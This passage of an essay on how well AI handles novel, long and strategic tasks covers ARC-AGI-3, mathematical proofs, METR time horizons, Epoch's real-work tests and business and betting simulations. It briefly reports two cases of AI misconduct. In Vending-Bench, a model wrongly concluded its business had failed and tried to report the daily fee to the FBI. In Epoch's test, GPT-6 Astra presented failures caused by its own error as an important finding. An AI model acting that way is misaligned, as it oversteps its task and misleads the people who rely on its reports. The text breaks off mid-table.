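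Preserving a model's reasoning adds no information about the games, and human players also remember what they were just thinking, so the higher scores are the fairer comparison with people. The lower scores are still useful to anyone deploying a model because they show how much its ability to learn a new environment depends on the memory that the surrounding software provides.

### From coloured cells to rules

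ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra built what the organization calls a compact symbolic world model of each unfamiliar game. GPT-6 Astra wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the position and planning its moves.

Suppose, for example, that a key slides a red square until it hits a wall, and that the level ends when the square stops on a grey cell. The screen has 4,096 cells, but a player who has worked out these rules needs to track only the square, the walls and the target. If the solution takes 12 key presses and there are five keys, there are 5^12 possible sequences, or about 244 million, which is too many to try in the game. With the rules written down, the player can think through the promising sequences without using any actions, then play only the one that works.

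The rules also help a player choose experiments. If one explanation predicts that the square will stop at a blue cell and another predicts that it will pass through, sliding it towards a blue cell will rule out one of them. When each test halves the remaining explanations, ten tests are enough to single out one from 1,024. Felin and Holweg admire the Wright brothers for a similar approach, in which they used a causal theory to decide what to try next and collected data that didn't exist before.

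Earlier programs played differently. The winner of a 2025 preview contest trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried as many of those actions as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a newer system that searches for rules explicitly. It tests a hypothesis with a short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful pieces of code. Its weights don't change in response to the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in its files and its working memory. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using an openly available language model on a single graphics card. Because Frieder designed the system for this competition, its score is weaker evidence of general ability than GPT-6 Astra's scores, but it shows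 that the method works with a much smaller model.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, called GPT-6 Astra impressive and relayed reports that it was a genuine advance, in comments that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI* on a physics forum. He also found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic world models, which he had recommended for nearly a decade. The result supports his view that explicit rules are valuable. It offers less clear support for building symbolic machinery into AI by hand, since GPT-6 Astra devised its own notation for each game. The result also counts against *Mean Articulation Machines*, which cites Marcus for the view that language models only imitate the way people talk about causes. GPT-6 Astra solved games it had never seen in fewer actions than most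 people need, which imitating such talk would not explain.

Practice on similar games may explain part of the rise in scores from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months. The foundation believes that companies' models had trained on large numbers of puzzles like those in the first two versions of the test, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving one such puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own code for colours, in which 3 means green, although nobody had told it the code. Developers could likewise have generated thousands of games resembling ARC-AGI-3 between March and September. This wouldn't have given them the answers, because the 55 test games are secret and most of their mechanics don't appear in the public ones. But GPT-6 Astra may already have practised discovering rules in coloured grids, even though each game's rules were new to it, whereas the human players had no practice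 with the format.

The competition for outside teams was harder because their systems had to run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56%, and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first prize for a research paper on a system that stores everything a model has seen and done and lets it search that record with code, and this memory again accounted for much of the improvement.

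### New results in mathematics

The solution to a game is new to the player but not to the game's designer. Felin and Holweg's claim is about knowledge that is new to everyone, so the mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence about it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. The conjecture is that if a network of points joined by lines stays in one piece whichever single line is removed, some set of loops together uses every line exactly twice. OpenAI later produced a proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

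*Mean Articulation Machines* describes even strong models as brittle on novel proofs and attributes most of their success in mathematics to recombining familiar patterns. The claim about brittleness is now out of date. The claim about recombination may still be partly true, but human mathematicians also build proofs largely from known techniques. If recombination is enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis, relying on it no longer limits much what a model can discover.

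The proofs also show how a system can overcome its bias toward common ideas. Suppose the right approach is so unusual that a model produces it once in a thousand attempts. After 3,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. The hard part is then recognising the good attempt among thousands of bad ones. In mathematics, a computer can do this by checking a formal proof line by line. Felin and Holweg's model of 1633 had no such check, so it couldn't distinguish Galileo from the astrologers. It would have been better able to do so with a telescope and a way to compare predictions with observations.

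Part of their argument still holds, because people formulated all three of these mathematical problems. In another footnote, they rank the ability to formulate a problem above the ability to solve one, and give the Wrights' division of flight into lift, propulsion and steering as an example. Alpöge's proof was also joint work, so it is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. The Wrights had to defy a consensus, but the proofs did not require that, since most mathematicians already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team's view of the year is that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. Their next test, planned for early 2027, will target what they call the invention gap, with tasks that need a new idea and not just known ones.

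### Why these environments are forgiving

The ARC-AGI-3 games are new to the player but stable. The rules never change during a game, and nothing moves until the player acts. Every action produces a visible result at once, and a player who gets stuck can usually undo a move or restart the level. The designers also made sure that an ordinary person can find a solution in about 20 minutes. Proofs can also be checked, and the rules of logic never change.

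A decision can therefore be unfamiliar and still suit AI, at least when the system can experiment easily and find out quickly whether it was right. The manufacturer with a new kind of product could form hypotheses about its customers in the same way, and a model could help choose the most informative tests. Small trials might answer some questions within weeks. But if the only real test is to launch a product and wait three years for the results, ten tests run one after another would take thirty years.

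## Carrying out long tasks when progress can be checked

Launching a product and waiting three years for the result takes a long time but few steps. A programmer translating a large program into another language may take thousands of steps that depend on earlier ones, but can run the new code and see within seconds whether it behaves like the old. People who expect AI to fail at tasks like the programmer's usually argue that small errors accumulate.

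### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the whole task. The chance of completing n steps is then

P = pⁿ.

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000. In 2023 lectures, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used this calculation to argue that models that write one word at a time can't produce long correct answers.

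The formula also gives a reason for optimism. An agent has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 at 99% reliability per step and 693 at 99.9%. That increase in reliability would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues made this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) and tested how well language models carry out a long plan. They gave each model a list that paired words with numbers. At every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own, so any failure came from execution. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

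Accuracy also fell as the task went on, so the errors weren't independent. This was partly because the record grew longer. When the researchers edited the record to contain more or fewer wrong answers, they found that models also made more mistakes after seeing more of their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that wrote out a chain of thought before answering mostly avoided it. The best of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one go.

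### Why imitators drift, and how correction helps

Robotics researchers had already explained why one mistake can lead to others. For example, a network might learn to steer from recordings of a good driver who keeps to the middle of the lane. The recordings then contain almost no examples of a car near the edge. If the network makes a small error and drifts towards the edge, it faces a situation it has barely trained on (a distribution shift caused by its own error), and a second error becomes more likely.

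Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let ε be the chance that the imitator acts differently from the expert in situations the expert meets, and T the number of steps. If each step costs between 0 and 1, depending on how badly things are going, then the total expected cost J satisfies

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

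The square arises because the first error could happen at any of T steps, with a chance of about ε at each, and can spoil up to T steps. If ε is 0.001, the extra cost could reach 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200. If each error spoiled only its own step, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

A year later Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, published a remedy called DAgger. The imitator drives, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches, and the researchers add those answers to the training data and train again. The extra loss over T steps is then roughly uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong step can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in situations the imitator reaches. If an expert can always bring the car back to the middle of the lane within five steps, u is about 5, and the extra loss over 100 steps falls from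 10 to 0.5. In a racing game, an imitator trained this way eventually stopped falling off the track, while one trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off, however many laps it received.

The remedy works only if mistakes can be repaired. If the car has gone over a cliff, the expert can't bring it back, so u is as large as the number of steps left, and the total error can again grow with the square of the number of steps in the task.

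Language models also start out by imitating human text. Trial-and-error training then puts them in situations that their own actions created, including those that follow their mistakes. This is probably one reason newer agents recover better from errors.

Tests during a task can do even more than this kind of training. If the agent that is 99% reliable at each step has 1,000 steps to complete, can test only the finished work and must start again after a failure, it will need about 23,000 attempts on average. If it can test each block of ten steps and redo only the blocks that fail, it will finish after about 1,106 steps on average. But the tests have to be good, because if they miss one faulty block in ten, the finished work has only about a 35% chance of being free of errors.

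Proof checkers are among the most reliable tests of whether work is correct. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math used one on the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, dozens of AI agents produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. They also found errors, most of them minor, that human readers had missed in the published arguments. However, mathematicians had already worked out the proof, and Axiom's staff directed the agents.

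Feedback helps only if the agent responds to it sensibly. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine business. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, starting with $500 and ending with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried the task ended with $844. But every model failed in some runs. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, decided that the business had failed, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

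Andon Labs later released a harder version that lasts a simulated year and again starts with $500. Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, so the main remaining difficulty was running the business well rather than operating steadily for a year.

### How game programs plan ahead

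Chess programs solved a version of the long-task problem years before language models did. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018, combined search and self-play. To search, the program uses the rules to work out which positions could follow from the current one, and which could follow from those. It can't follow every line to the end of the game, so a neural network estimates the chance of winning from the positions where the search stops.

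AlphaZero's network started with random weights and learned its estimates by playing against itself. Search usually finds a better move than the network would pick without it, so training adjusts the network towards the moves the search chose and towards the actual results of the games. The improved network then makes the next search better. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. At an hour a game, a person playing nonstop would need about 5,000 years. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a program already far stronger than any human, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

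Search needs accurate predictions of what each move leads to. With the rules of chess, a program can compute the exact board after any sequence of 40 moves. If it had to guess the result of each move and was right 99% of the time, its predicted board after 40 moves would be correct only 67% of the time. Self-play also requires a way to play millions of games using little compute and to determine each result with certainty.

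MuZero, AlphaZero's 2020 successor, loosened the first requirement by planning with a model of the game it had learned from experience instead of a copy of the rules. It matched AlphaZero at chess, but it still learned from millions of games played under the true rules. A company can let a program practise just as often in a simulated market, but the program will also learn the simulator's errors.

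### METR's time horizon

Programming tasks don't have a standard number of steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their length by how long they take people to complete. It introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). At the time, METR wrote that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

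METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the human time. One way to write that curve is

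P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the *50% time horizon*, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only one hour.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it. When agents succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task, because 1,000 people could each do one.

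METR's results also show that the simple formula pⁿ leaves out important differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin flip, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result six times in a row. Much of the difference between success and failure therefore depends on what a particular task demands, and less on how many chances the agent has to make a mistake.

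The horizon has grown quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of under four minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. For models since 2023 alone, the doubling time was 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161.

After that, the models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude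 Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable.

METR published new measurements in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days), which is near the fast end of January's interval. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

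The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a LessWrong user, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would not change the growth rate, because if every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles.

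METR's method also slightly overstates human performance because it leaves failed human attempts out of its averages. Including those attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by ten does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 in the length of tasks that models can complete.

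### Lower scores on real work

METR's main tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while Epoch's designer produced a simple chart.

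In November Epoch repeated the test with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard. But Epoch had already dropped one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects, which had a median length of about 11 hours. Human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects in 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus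 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement in 13 months, but the best agent still does worse than the freelancer on most projects.

AI companies have also begun to publish data on how agents perform inside their own research teams. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents' success rates on tasks from its researchers had generally risen between January and July. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, in effect acting as the expert in Ross and Bagnell's remedy.

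In November 2026, OpenAI published a second report under the main title *Research acceleration*. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives some of its figures. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Checking training runs is more routine, so this contrast fits the common claim that AI is better suited to routine work. But engineers can test inference code too, which suggests that having a test is not always enough for agents to succeed.

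In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such data discredit forecasts based on METR's curve. He compared 80% horizons using OpenAI's internal data and similar figures that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. For the same models, he found that METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he put the METR-style horizon at 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

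Naam's METR-style figures come from a conversion of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, not from METR's own measurements. METR also distrusted horizons above 16 hours on its old tasks. The exact ratios are therefore uncertain, but it is hard to dispute that there is a gap, since OpenAI also says that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

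### What could account for the gap

Accumulating errors probably explain only part of why agents fail. Agents at OpenAI fail at one in five requests that would take a person about 12 minutes, so long chains of steps can't be the main reason. Their success rate also seems to fall rather slowly as requests get longer, from 80% at about 12 minutes to 46% at two to four hours.

One likely cause is a difference in how human time is measured. METR times professionals who are new to each task, while an OpenAI researcher knows the company's code. The 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the code, a task that counts as three hours on METR's scale might count as 10 to 36 minutes on OpenAI's. The estimates could therefore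 differ even if the agent were equally capable in both cases.

Some requests at work are also vague or impossible, as critics of Naam's comparison have pointed out, but METR removes confusing or broken tasks when it finds them. If 15% of requests of every length were impossible to fulfil, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. For the agent with a four-hour horizon in the earlier example, this alone would cut the 80% horizon from an hour to 15 minutes.

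An employer expects work to be right in every respect that matters, but an automatic test checks only a few. If a report has 20 requirements and an agent meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 36% of its reports will meet all 20. In follow-up work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

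Trial-and-error training widens the difference because it needs a way to score millions of attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Epoch AI warned that the same speedup might not have occurred in other kinds of work. Similarly, Naam says researchers prefer benchmark tasks that a computer can mark.

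The published data don't show how much each cause contributes, and the mix probably varies. On the Remote Labor Index, for instance, the agent gets the same brief and files the freelancer got, so missing knowledge of the company can't explain much. In 2025 the most common problems were poor quality and incomplete or unusable files.

Agents can also miss a failure that is visible in their own results. When Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models, the agent allowed them too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. Hong and colleagues report that the agent then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The experiment ran to the end and produced a plausible result, without the error message that usually follows a crash, so someone who understood its purpose had to notice the mistake.

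## Strategic choices whose results come late

An agent that misreads a pilot experiment can rerun it the same afternoon, but a manufacturer that builds a factory for a new kind of product may need five years to learn that something went wrong. By then it has made hundreds of decisions about the site, machinery, prices and staff, and it can't tell from a loss in the accounts which of them caused it.

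Researchers call this the *credit-assignment problem*. It affects any learner, human or machine, that makes many decisions and gets one result.

### Working out which decisions mattered

In trial-and-error training, or *reinforcement learning*, a program makes decisions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the decisions that came before a high reward. The simplest version treats all the decisions in an attempt alike. If a chess program wins a game with 37 good moves and 3 blunders, training makes all 40 moves more likely. Blunders occur more often in defeats, so the program does learn to avoid them, but only over many games.

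The number of attempts this takes grows with the number of decisions. Suppose a result is the sum of T independent decisions. Each adds 1 if it is good and subtracts 1 if it is bad, and the learner starts by choosing at random. To judge one decision, it compares the average result when it chose one option with the average when it chose the other. The true difference is 2, but the other T − 1 decisions also vary and blur the comparison. For the difference to be twice its standard error, a common rough test, the learner needs

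n = 4(T − 1)

attempts. That is 36 attempts for 10 decisions and nearly 4,000 for 1,000. If the learner could see the effect of each decision separately, one attempt would be enough. Luck has the same effect as extra decisions. If the economy moves the result as much as 100 of these decisions do together, the learner needs another 400 attempts.

During its training, AlphaZero played 4,000 games of chess about every three seconds. A company might build a handful of factories in a generation.

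Running estimates of the chance of winning, like AlphaZero's, offer a way around the wait for a final result. If the estimate drops from 60% to 35% after a move and the opponent's reply, the program can blame that move at once. Many learning methods use this idea. They adjust a decision according to

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the estimated value of the situation before the decision, V(s′) is the estimated value afterwards, and r is any reward received in between. A positive δ means that things went better than expected.

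Managers make a similar estimate when they treat early orders as a sign of later sales. AlphaZero learned its estimates from millions of finished games, but a company with a new product has no finished cases of its own to learn from. It has to assume that early orders predict later sales, and the enthusiasts who order early may be quite unlike the customers it needs in year five.

### How discounting shrinks a distant reward

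Reinforcement learning often gives later rewards less weight. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the program tries to maximise

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the *discount factor* γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps ahead keeps 37% of its value and a reward 500 steps ahead keeps less than 0.7%. The program would take a reward of 1 now over a reward of 150 in 500 steps.

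Designers accept this partly because distant rewards are noisy. Raising γ to 0.999 would preserve 61% of the value of a reward 500 steps ahead. But if every step adds the same amount of random variation, the variance of the total would be about ten times as large, so the program would need roughly ten times as many attempts to learn.

The discount applies to each step, however long a step lasts. With γ at 0.99, an agent that acts once a month values a payoff ten years away at 30% of its full amount, much as a company with demanding investors might. An agent that acts once a day with the same γ gives that payoff almost no weight. The same discount factor can therefore be sensible for one agent and far too short-sighted for another facing the same decision.

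Developers often train language models by giving each finished attempt one score, without discounting later rewards. Late results then count in full, but the training method has to spread the credit over thousands of words and actions.

### Why training favours quick checks

Trial-and-error training needs many results, whatever the discount. If a software test takes a minute, one computer can score 1,440 attempts a day, and a data centre can run thousands of tests at once. If a result takes three years, the model that made the decision will be long out of date by then. A company also can't launch the same product a thousand times to see which launch works best.

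Newsroom America reports that developers find reinforcement learning harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. This helps to explain the recent gains in coding and mathematics, where success is often clearer and quicker to confirm.

Models therefore get little direct practice at strategic decisions, but they don't necessarily make them badly, because some of what they learn from text, code and mathematics may carry over. Human strategists also get little practice. To compare the two without waiting years for results, researchers mostly use business simulations, which compress a decade into an hour or two but contain only the surprises their designers included.

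In 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues reported in Harvard Business Review on a University of Cambridge experiment that put GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, in charge of a simulated car company. They compared it with 344 people, among them students and senior bank executives. GPT-4o beat the best of them on most measures, including profit and market share. But the simulated board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students, because GPT-4o coped badly with shocks such as a collapse in demand during a pandemic. The result fits the common claim that AI is better suited to routine environments than to long-range planning, although it concerns one model that is now more than two years old.

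### Eight years at a battery company

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 34 language models played Back Bay Battery, a simulation popular in business schools. The player manages a fictional battery maker for eight simulated years. At the start, 80% of revenue comes from an established type of battery and 20% from supercapacitors, a newer technology with few customers. Each year the player enters 14 numbers: a sales forecast and a price for each technology, and a research budget for each of five aspects of each technology.

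The research budget can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue, so it never covers everything worth doing. Around the fourth year, foreign competitors push down prices for the established batteries, and the player can soften the decline but not prevent it. Supercapacitors need several years of concentrated research before many customers want them, but their sales can then grow extremely fast. A player who ignores them can earn good profits for a while but ends up with a shrinking company, while one who commits to them too early loses the profits that pay for the research.

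The player can also lose the job. This happens if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year or stay more than 20% short for over three years, or if the company makes a loss three years in a row.

Teaching notes for the simulation are online, so a model might have memorised how to win. Allen and McDonald therefore rewrote the briefing and replaced the distinctive names, calling the company "EnergyCo" and the supercapacitor the "Quantum Storage Cell". When they asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers that matched the teaching materials. None gave useful advice when asked about EnergyCo. This is decent evidence that the models couldn't use the new names to recall the solution. A model could still recognise the general pattern of a new product disrupting an old one, but Allen and McDonald wanted to allow that kind of knowledge.

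The comparison data came from the first attempts of 249 business students at a leading American university, in five cohorts between 2018 and 2025. Each student spent an hour or two on the simulation. Their companies earned an average profit of $62 million over the simulation, but profits varied widely. The published standard error implies a standard deviation of about $80 million.

The combined score has three equal parts:

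score = (P + R + E) / 3

P is total profit. E is final-year revenue from supercapacitors, a proxy for the company's prospects. R is all other revenue over the eight years. Allen and McDonald rescaled each part so that the worst run in the data gets 0 and the best gets 1.

Models from 2022 and 2023 did much worse than the students. Scores then rose until, in early 2025, several models beat the student average. OpenAI's o3-mini came first, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But some of the most capable models of 2025, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below the student average. The 13 models with openly available weights generally scored well below the leading companies' models.

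The stronger models tended to earn high profits from the old batteries and neglect the new ones. In one run, GPT-5 paused all supercapacitor research, citing long lead times and a poor fit with current market demand. Allen and McDonald interpret this as a bias towards exploiting the existing business, and suggest that training for coding, chat and science may have weakened the models' handling of uncertainty.

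The models' dates only partly explain which ones beat the students. The tested versions of o3 and o4-mini are both dated 16 April 2025, but the smaller o4-mini beat the students and o3 did not.

### Was protecting the old business a mistake?

The choice of weights can change which company wins. In a hypothetical pair of runs, a cautious company scores 1.0 for profit, 0.3 for other revenue and 0.1 for final supercapacitor revenue, while a balanced company scores 0.6 on all three. With equal weights, the balanced company wins by 0.60 to 0.47. If profit counts for half the score and the other two parts for a quarter each, they tie at 0.60. With any more weight on profit, the cautious company wins.

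The two revenue measures also overlap (their correlation was 0.76 in the models' runs), so growth in supercapacitors can raise two of the three parts at once. Allen and McDonald acknowledge that the ranking depends on the weights, and they publish the separate measures too.

Under the standard instructions, the models only had to make the coming year's decisions. Nobody told them which aim to pursue, and a manager with no other guidance might reasonably aim for profit. The students got no stated aim either, but they were taking a course on disruption and on balancing old businesses against new ones, so they probably expected the simulation to reward investment in the newer technology. Some of their advantage over GPT-5 may therefore reflect a hint from the course that GPT-5 didn't get.

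A different aim can't explain everything, though, because the stronger models also lost the job earlier, which would not serve any sensible aim. Allen and McDonald reran the test with instructions to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing markets profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, and still did worse than the smaller models had done under the earlier, vague instructions. The smaller models did worse than before. For example, o3-mini spent so heavily on supercapacitors that it made losses and lost the job much sooner.

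o3-mini's win also looks less far-sighted on closer inspection. It did noticeably worse in an easier mode where players can't lose the job. It had succeeded largely because its cautious pricing kept it employed, and in many runs it invested very little in supercapacitors and ended with about $50 million in revenue from them. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, came first in the easier mode. The project's results page, *BBB Benchmark*, describes steady improvement followed by a recent regression, but leaves out GPT-5.2's win as an exception. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so the study can't show whether the regression continued into 2026.

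A deeper limitation is that supercapacitors have the potential to take off in every run of the simulation, so a player who always favors new technology looks wise. In reality, many promising technologies never find a market, and GPT-5's caution would have been the better policy if supercapacitors had failed. To distinguish good judgment from a lucky bias, researchers would need many scenarios, some where the new technology succeeds and some where it fails, with early evidence that helps a careful player tell them apart.

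### A season of betting

Sports betting, by contrast, offers many similar decisions, and each result arrives within days. But luck affects each bet so much that a bettor may need years to find out whether a strategy works.

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker et al., 2026) gave language models a simulated £100,000 to bet on the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, England's top football division. The models received bookmakers' odds, results going back to 1993 and detailed player statistics, with new data after each of the 120 match days. They had to write their own prediction programs and decide how much to stake to make the money grow as much as possible in the long run. One season took 500 to 1,000 actions.

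Grady and colleagues named the test after John Kelly, who worked out in 1956 how much to stake on a favourable bet. If p is the chance of winning and r is the profit on each pound staked, the fraction of one's money to stake is

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r.

This stake gives the fastest long-run growth, provided that p is correct. At even odds, r is 1 and the formula becomes 2p − 1, so a bettor who believes the chance is 60% stakes 20%. If the true chance is only 50%, a typical series of 100 bets has 50 wins and 50 losses. Each win multiplies the money by 1.2 and each loss by 0.8, which leaves

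1.2⁵⁰ × 0.8⁵⁰ = 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13,

or 13% of the original amount. The bets themselves are fair, so the average over all possible series is still 100%, but a few very lucky bettors account for most of it.

Experienced bettors stake only part of what the formula recommends, which slows growth when their estimate is right but limits losses when it is wrong. After 100 bets in this example, a bettor who stakes 10% instead of 20% typically keeps 61% of the money if the true chance of winning is 50%. If the chance is 60%, the smaller stakes multiply the money by about 4.5, compared with 7.5 for the full stakes.

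It isn't enough to predict matches well, because the odds already contain other people's predictions. If p* is the true chance of each outcome, p the bettor's estimate and q the chance implied by fair odds, the expected growth per bet under Kelly's rule is

g = Σ p* · log(p / q), summed over the outcomes.

This is positive only if the bettor's estimates are closer to the truth than the market's, as measured in information theory. The odds in KellyBench also included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%. With that margin, a winning £1 bet on one of two equally likely outcomes returns about £1.90 instead of £2, so the bettor has to win 52.7% of the time to break even.

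A skilled bettor who wins such bets 55% of the time has an expected profit of about 4.5 pence per pound, while the result of a single bet varies by around 94 pence. The average profit would take about 1,800 bets to reach twice its standard error. That is nearly five seasons of betting on every match, by which time the players and managers will have changed.

### Losses, and what the experts would have done

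Each of the five models in the main test lost money on average over its five runs, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. Because returns depend partly on luck, Grady and colleagues also asked people with experience at professional betting funds to write a 52-point rubric for judging the quality of a strategy. The table gives average returns and, where available, the rubric score as a percentage of the maximum.

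| Bettor | Return | Bets | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with two years' experience of football models | +5.1% | 39 | 73.1% |
| AI researcher new to betting | −4.3% | 140 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | 115 | 22.3% |
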